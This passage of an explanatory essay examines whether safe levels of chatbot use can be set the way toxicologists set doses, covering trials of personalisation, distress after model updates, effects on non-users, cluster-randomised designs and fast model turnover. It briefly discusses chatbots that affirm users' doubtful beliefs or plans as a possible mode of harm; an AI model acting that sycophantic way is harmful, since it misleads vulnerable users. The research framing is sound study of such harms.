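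Trials can also measure how much the adaptation matters. In *Tailored to you*, researchers at Google DeepMind had 992 people talk to a chatbot about their relationships on five consecutive days. The chatbot had summaries of earlier conversations for one group, a profile based on a questionnaire for another, and no information about the user for a third. In the third group, closeness to the chatbot rose by about 0.15 points per session, and personalisation did not significantly change that rate.

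This suggests that some results carry over from one form of a chatbot to another. But given the margin of error, the rise could be up to 0.09 points per session steeper with memory, and a chatbot with five days of notes has far less to draw on than one with a year's. The two kinds of personalisation also had different effects on one outcome. After the study, people whose chatbot had their questionnaire profile were more comfortable asking human experts for advice than people whose chatbot had no information (by 0.29 standard deviations), but people whose chatbot had a memory were not.

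The closest model for handling chatbot updates is the regulation of biological medicines. Living cells produce these drugs, so even a change in the manufacturing process can alter them slightly. The European Medicines Agency's *Comparability of Biotechnological/Biological Products* (2005) requires the old and new versions to be "highly similar", but not necessarily identical. The European Medicines Agency (2007) describes a comparison that starts with laboratory tests and adds animal or human studies only if necessary. These additional studies, called bridging studies, let the manufacturer apply existing results to the changed product.

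For a chatbot, the laboratory tests would measure its outputs, such as how warm or sycophantic its replies are. But a drug company can rely on laboratory tests alone only if it knows enough to predict whether the differences it finds will matter to patients. Chatbot developers mostly don't yet know enough to make that prediction for users. The agency also warns that minor changes can matter when a dose–response curve is steep or bell-shaped. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, attachment peaked at moderate warmth, so even a small change in warmth might affect attachment.

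#### When the update does the harm

Switching users from one version of a chatbot to another may hurt them even if both versions are equally safe. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes a study by De Freitas and colleagues of 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after two updates: Replika's removal of erotic role-play in February 2023 and the arrival of GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025. The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% in the Replika forum and from 20% to 33% in the ChatGPT forum. Users wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". Of the posts that expressed this kind of loss, about 20% in the Replika forum and 15% in the ChatGPT forum also mentioned mental health, with words such as "depressed" or "suicide".

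The timing makes it hard to doubt that the updates upset people, but the percentages don't show how many. If the number of other posts stayed the same, a rise from 13% to 38% would require about four times as many negative posts, and a small group of angry users could have written them. De Freitas told Boles that people who post on Reddit are probably heavier users than average, and that the study captured their language but didn't assess them clinically.

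Changes to a drug can also cause problems. After Merck changed the inactive ingredients of a thyroid medicine in France in 2017, tens of thousands of patients reported side effects, although a study had found the old and new versions equivalent on average.

To detect harm from switching chatbot versions, researchers have to include people who are used to the old version. In this invented example, three randomised groups use a chatbot for eight weeks and then rate their distress from 0 to 100.

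| First four weeks | Last four weeks | Average distress |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | Old version | 20 |
| New version | New version | 18 |
| Old version | New version | 27 |

People who had to switch to the new version are 9 points more distressed than people who had it all along. A study of newcomers would miss this and find the new version slightly better. A company could measure the harm in existing users by randomising the order in which they get an update, but this would not prevent it. A safe level for each version would still not account for the risk of switching between them.

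### Words act through meaning

The pesticide rotenone blocks the same protein in a rat as in a person. Toxicologists rely on shared mechanisms like this when they apply results from one species to another, one person to another, or high doses to low ones. A sentence has no such fixed target. "It's fine to stay in tonight" was bad advice for Martin, but it may be good advice for a nurse who has just worked a double shift.

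A message's effect can even depend on who the reader thinks wrote it. In a 2024 experiment by Yidan Yin and colleagues, AI-written messages made people feel more heard than human-written ones, but people felt less heard when a message was labelled as coming from an AI. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) found that users' reactions to losing a chatbot companion depended on whom or what they held responsible, how final the loss seemed, and how human they considered the companion. Correcting false beliefs wouldn't necessarily prevent the grief. Scientific American reported that users of the companion app Soulmate felt deep grief after it shut down, although they understood that the chatbot was not a real person.

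People vary in their sensitivity to chemicals too, but sensitivity to what a chatbot says may be harder to identify in advance and may change faster. A peanut allergy can be fatal, yet a doctor can often identify it in advance, and it rarely comes and goes within a week. Someone's sensitivity to a sentence about their marriage may change after one quarrel.

One way around this is to group exposures by how they cause harm, which toxicologists call their mode of action. Organophosphate pesticides differ chemically but all block the same enzyme in the nervous system, so the US Environmental Protection Agency assesses them together. It converts the dose of each into an equivalent amount of one reference pesticide. Researchers could define two modes of action for chatbots in a similar way:

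- **Affirmation:** the chatbot endorses a doubtful belief or plan. The dose is the number and strength of the endorsements.
- **Displacement:** time with the chatbot replaces time with other people. The dose is the number of hours of human contact lost.

If affirmation causes the harm, a neutral chatbot should be safer than an affirming one, even when people use it for just as long. If displacement causes it, word games that take up the same amount of time should be about as harmful as the chatbot. Guingrich and Graziano found no significant difference between the chatbot and word games, but they had no group that carried on as usual, so they couldn't tell whether both did equal harm through displacement or neither had an effect.

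This grouping makes the results much more useful than a count of minutes, but it doesn't provide a fixed potency. "You were right to leave" may free Daniel from undeserved guilt, or it may stop him from seeing what he did wrong. Li and colleagues cite a study of adolescents in which social media use was linked to higher momentary wellbeing for some and lower for others. Researchers therefore have to specify in advance which kinds of people to compare, and they may not know which differences matter.

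The meaning of a reply can also change over the years. A warm message from a machine may have more or less effect on people who grew up with such messages. A dose–response curve could therefore go out of date even if the chatbot stayed the same.

### Other people's doses

Toxicology tests typically assume that a dose affects only the animal that receives it, but chatbot use can also affect people who never use one. Feeding cadmium to one rat doesn't damage the kidneys of the rat in the next cage. If a man stops phoning his brother because of his chatbot use, however, his brother loses that contact too.

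*Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms* (Felton, 2026) distinguishes the effect of one person giving up a technology from the effect of everyone giving it up. Someone who stops smoking in a cramped building full of smokers still breathes their smoke. Someone who leaves social media may likewise have friends who keep showing them posts, pass on their own low mood, or no longer meet in person. Felton suggests that trials of whole groups could also help researchers study widespread access to generative AI.

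There is little direct evidence on how chatbots affect people who don't use them. Hou, Man and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to ChatGPT*, interviewed 17 computing students, of whom 13 said that AI was now often an intermediary when they asked classmates for help, whether or not they used it themselves. One student who had never used ChatGPT said she still used it indirectly, because friends answered her questions with code from it. Interviews like these show how non-users can be affected, but not how often it happens or whether they end up lonelier.

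*How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (Tamai and Dan, 2026) simulated 20 students over 50 days. With an affirming chatbot, students confided in friends 8.9 times per 100 student-days, compared with 16.7 without a chatbot. But the simulation didn't let a student who consulted the chatbot after school also confide in a friend that day, so this rule caused some of the drop. *Human–AI interactions reshape the self and our social networks* (Teixeira, Shergill and Laban, 2026) argues that habits people form with chatbots spread to others. This is plausible but still needs testing.

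One person's chatbot use does not always affect other people. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers gave some patients access to a chatbot and found no sign that this affected the same doctors' other patients. A doctor's appointments may depend less on other people's chatbot use than a friendship does, because a friendship needs both people to keep it going.

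#### Randomising whole groups

Vaccine researchers have long dealt with treatments that also affect untreated people. In a trial published in 2009, Dipika Sur and colleagues randomly assigned 80 neighbourhoods in Kolkata to receive either a typhoid vaccine or a different vaccine. The typhoid vaccine reduced typhoid by 61% among vaccinated people and by 44% among their unvaccinated neighbours.

A chatbot trial could randomly assign some school classes to have no access, some to have access for a random half of the students, and some to have access for everyone. It might produce these invented loneliness scores:

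| Class | Students with the chatbot | Students without it |
|---|---|---|
| No access | – | 30 |
| Access for half | 34 | 33 |
| Access for everyone | 38 | – |

Giving every student in a class access to the chatbot raises loneliness by 8 points. In classes where half have access, non-users are 3 points lonelier than students in classes without the chatbot, and users are 1 point lonelier than non-users. An ordinary trial compares users with non-users, so it would measure an effect of only 1 point. It could also miss a benefit if the chatbot made users better company, because non-users would benefit too.

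Randomising groups takes more people, because classmates share teachers, friends and gossip, so their answers resemble each other. If any two classmates' answers have a correlation of ρ and each class has m students, researchers have to multiply the usual sample size by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

To detect an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, the five-group study needed 393 people per group. With ρ = 0.05, the numbers become:

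| What researchers randomise | People per group | Classes or schools per group |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 393 | – |
| Classes of 25 | 865 | 35 |
| Schools of 500 | about 10,200 | 21 |

The correlation is often lower in a whole school than in a class, which would make the requirement in the last row easier to meet. But many students will ignore the assignment. Felton cites a social media trial in which only about 33% of the other members of each group deactivated their accounts as asked. If similar noncompliance reduced the measured effect to a third, the trial would need nine times as many people, or about 310 classes per group.

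Even that would capture only effects within a class. If chatbots change what a whole country expects from friendship, researchers have no otherwise identical country to compare it with. They can compare places before and after a ban or an age limit, but places that introduce one usually differ in other ways from places that don't.

### Models that disappear before the results

A pesticide usually stays on sale long enough for a 12-month study to be useful. Chatbot models are replaced so quickly that researchers struggle to keep up. Llama-3.1-70B was already nine months old when Kirk and colleagues began their four-week trial. When Ibrahim and colleagues published their trial of GPT-4o in May 2026, OpenAI had already retired that model from ChatGPT.

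Researchers can make their results last longer by testing traits that many models share. Epidemiologists do something similar with air pollution. The mix of fine particles in city air changes with the season and the traffic, but regulators can still limit their total weight. If a year-long trial linked a certain level of warmth or sycophancy to loneliness, its results could apply to later models with the same level. Kirk and colleagues took a first step towards this by surveying 100 models and placing ordinary chatbots on the trial's scale of warmth.

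After each release, the developer could measure these traits and run a short bridging study with people. The study should ask whether the new model is worse than the old one by more than a chosen margin. Finding no significant difference is not enough, since a very small study would rarely find one. For a margin of 0.2 standard deviations, a 5% risk of wrongly passing a model at that margin, and an 80% chance of passing one that is no worse, it needs

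n = 2 × (1.645 + 0.84)² / 0.2²

or about 310 people per group. For a margin of 0.1, it needs about 1,240. A large company could afford this, although it would have to choose outcomes that appear within days and that longer trials have linked to later harm.

Small differences can also add up from one release to the next. If each of five successive models is 0.15 standard deviations worse than its predecessor, every comparison falls within the margin of 0.2, but the fifth model is 0.75 standard deviations worse than the original. The European Medicines Agency asks drug manufacturers to look for such drift over a series of changes. To detect it, chatbot developers could keep a copy of the model from the long trial and compare every new model with it.

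Results from trials of earlier models are less useful when a new model does something that none of them did. A trial of chatbots that wait for a message can't show how users are affected by one that phones them every evening, so a feature like that would need a new long trial.

A user's exposure can also last longer than any one product. *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT* (2026) describes people who respond to an update by giving the new model instructions or moving their companion to another platform. According to Fortune (2026), some users tried to recreate GPT-4o on their own computers through OpenAI's programming interface. Someone who uses chatbots for ten years will therefore use a series of models. Researchers can follow people for that long, but the result will be an average over versions, most of which will no longer be available when the study ends.

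### No safe way to find the harmful dose

The highest dose in an animal study shows toxicologists which organ to watch and how far ordinary exposure is from serious harm. Researchers can't run an equivalent test for chatbots, because animals can't converse with them, simulated users can't become lonely, and it would be unethical to look for a dose that makes people ill.

The trials so far have therefore stayed at the low end of daily use. Those that set a length for daily conversations mostly asked for between 5 and 20 minutes. The World Happiness Report (2026), in discussing the risk of depression and anxiety from social media, concentrates on people who use it for five or more hours a day. The report takes one side in a contested debate, but it is surely right to look at the heaviest users.

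If a trial tests only up to 10 minutes of use a day, the risk from longer daily use can only be guessed. The three invented curves below all give an extra risk of 1% at 10 minutes a day.

| Minutes a day | Levels off | Rises steadily | Accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.7% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 60 | 1.7% | 6% | 30% |
| 300 | 1.9% | 26% | Almost 100% |

No realistic trial could distinguish the curves at five minutes of use, but at five hours the chatbot harms either about one person in 50 or nearly everyone, depending on the curve. A benchmark dose within the tested range would still be usable, but estimates for the heaviest users, who most need protection, would not be.

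A trial that asks some heavy users to cut down is probably the best available substitute for a high-dose group. But Felton points out that quitting social media does not necessarily reverse the effects of joining it. A teenager who learned there to compare herself with others may continue to do so after she leaves. So even if a trial found little benefit from stopping, heavy use could still have done considerable harm.

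Doctors know a good deal about the effects of heavy drinking without having assigned anyone to drink heavily. It helped that a scarred liver is easy to recognise and that drinking is one of its main causes. Loneliness and depression have many causes, so reports of heavy chatbot users who suffer from them are much harder to interpret.

### Which failures can be repaired

The short life of models is the easiest problem to fix. Keeping frozen copies, studying traits that models share and running bridging studies would solve most of it, and this work requires money more than new ideas. The next easiest problem is that the chatbot being tested changes. Researchers can test its adaptation as part of the product and randomise the timing of updates, but each update may still hurt people who were attached to the old version.

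The effects of one person's use on other people are harder to measure. Trials of whole classes or workplaces can measure them locally, at several times the cost, but not across a whole society. The safe level found in an ordinary trial therefore applies only while other people's use stays about the same. If their use doubles, the level may no longer be safe.

Researchers can only partly make up for the lack of high doses. They could find a level of use at which harm is acceptably rare, but they may not be able to say how much worse the harm gets above it. Toxicologists can often reassure the public that a limit is a hundred times below the dose that harmed animals, but nobody could honestly say something similar about a limit for chatbots.

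The greatest limit on any safe level is that a chatbot's effects depend on what the conversations mean to the user. Better trials can describe this dependence but not remove it, so a number of minutes can be safe only for a particular kind of use by a particular kind of person. A trial might show, for example, that an hour a day of help with office work doesn't noticeably increase loneliness among people with an ordinary social life. That result would apply to Ruth and her spreadsheets, but not to Daniel, even though he spends the same hour with the same chatbot.
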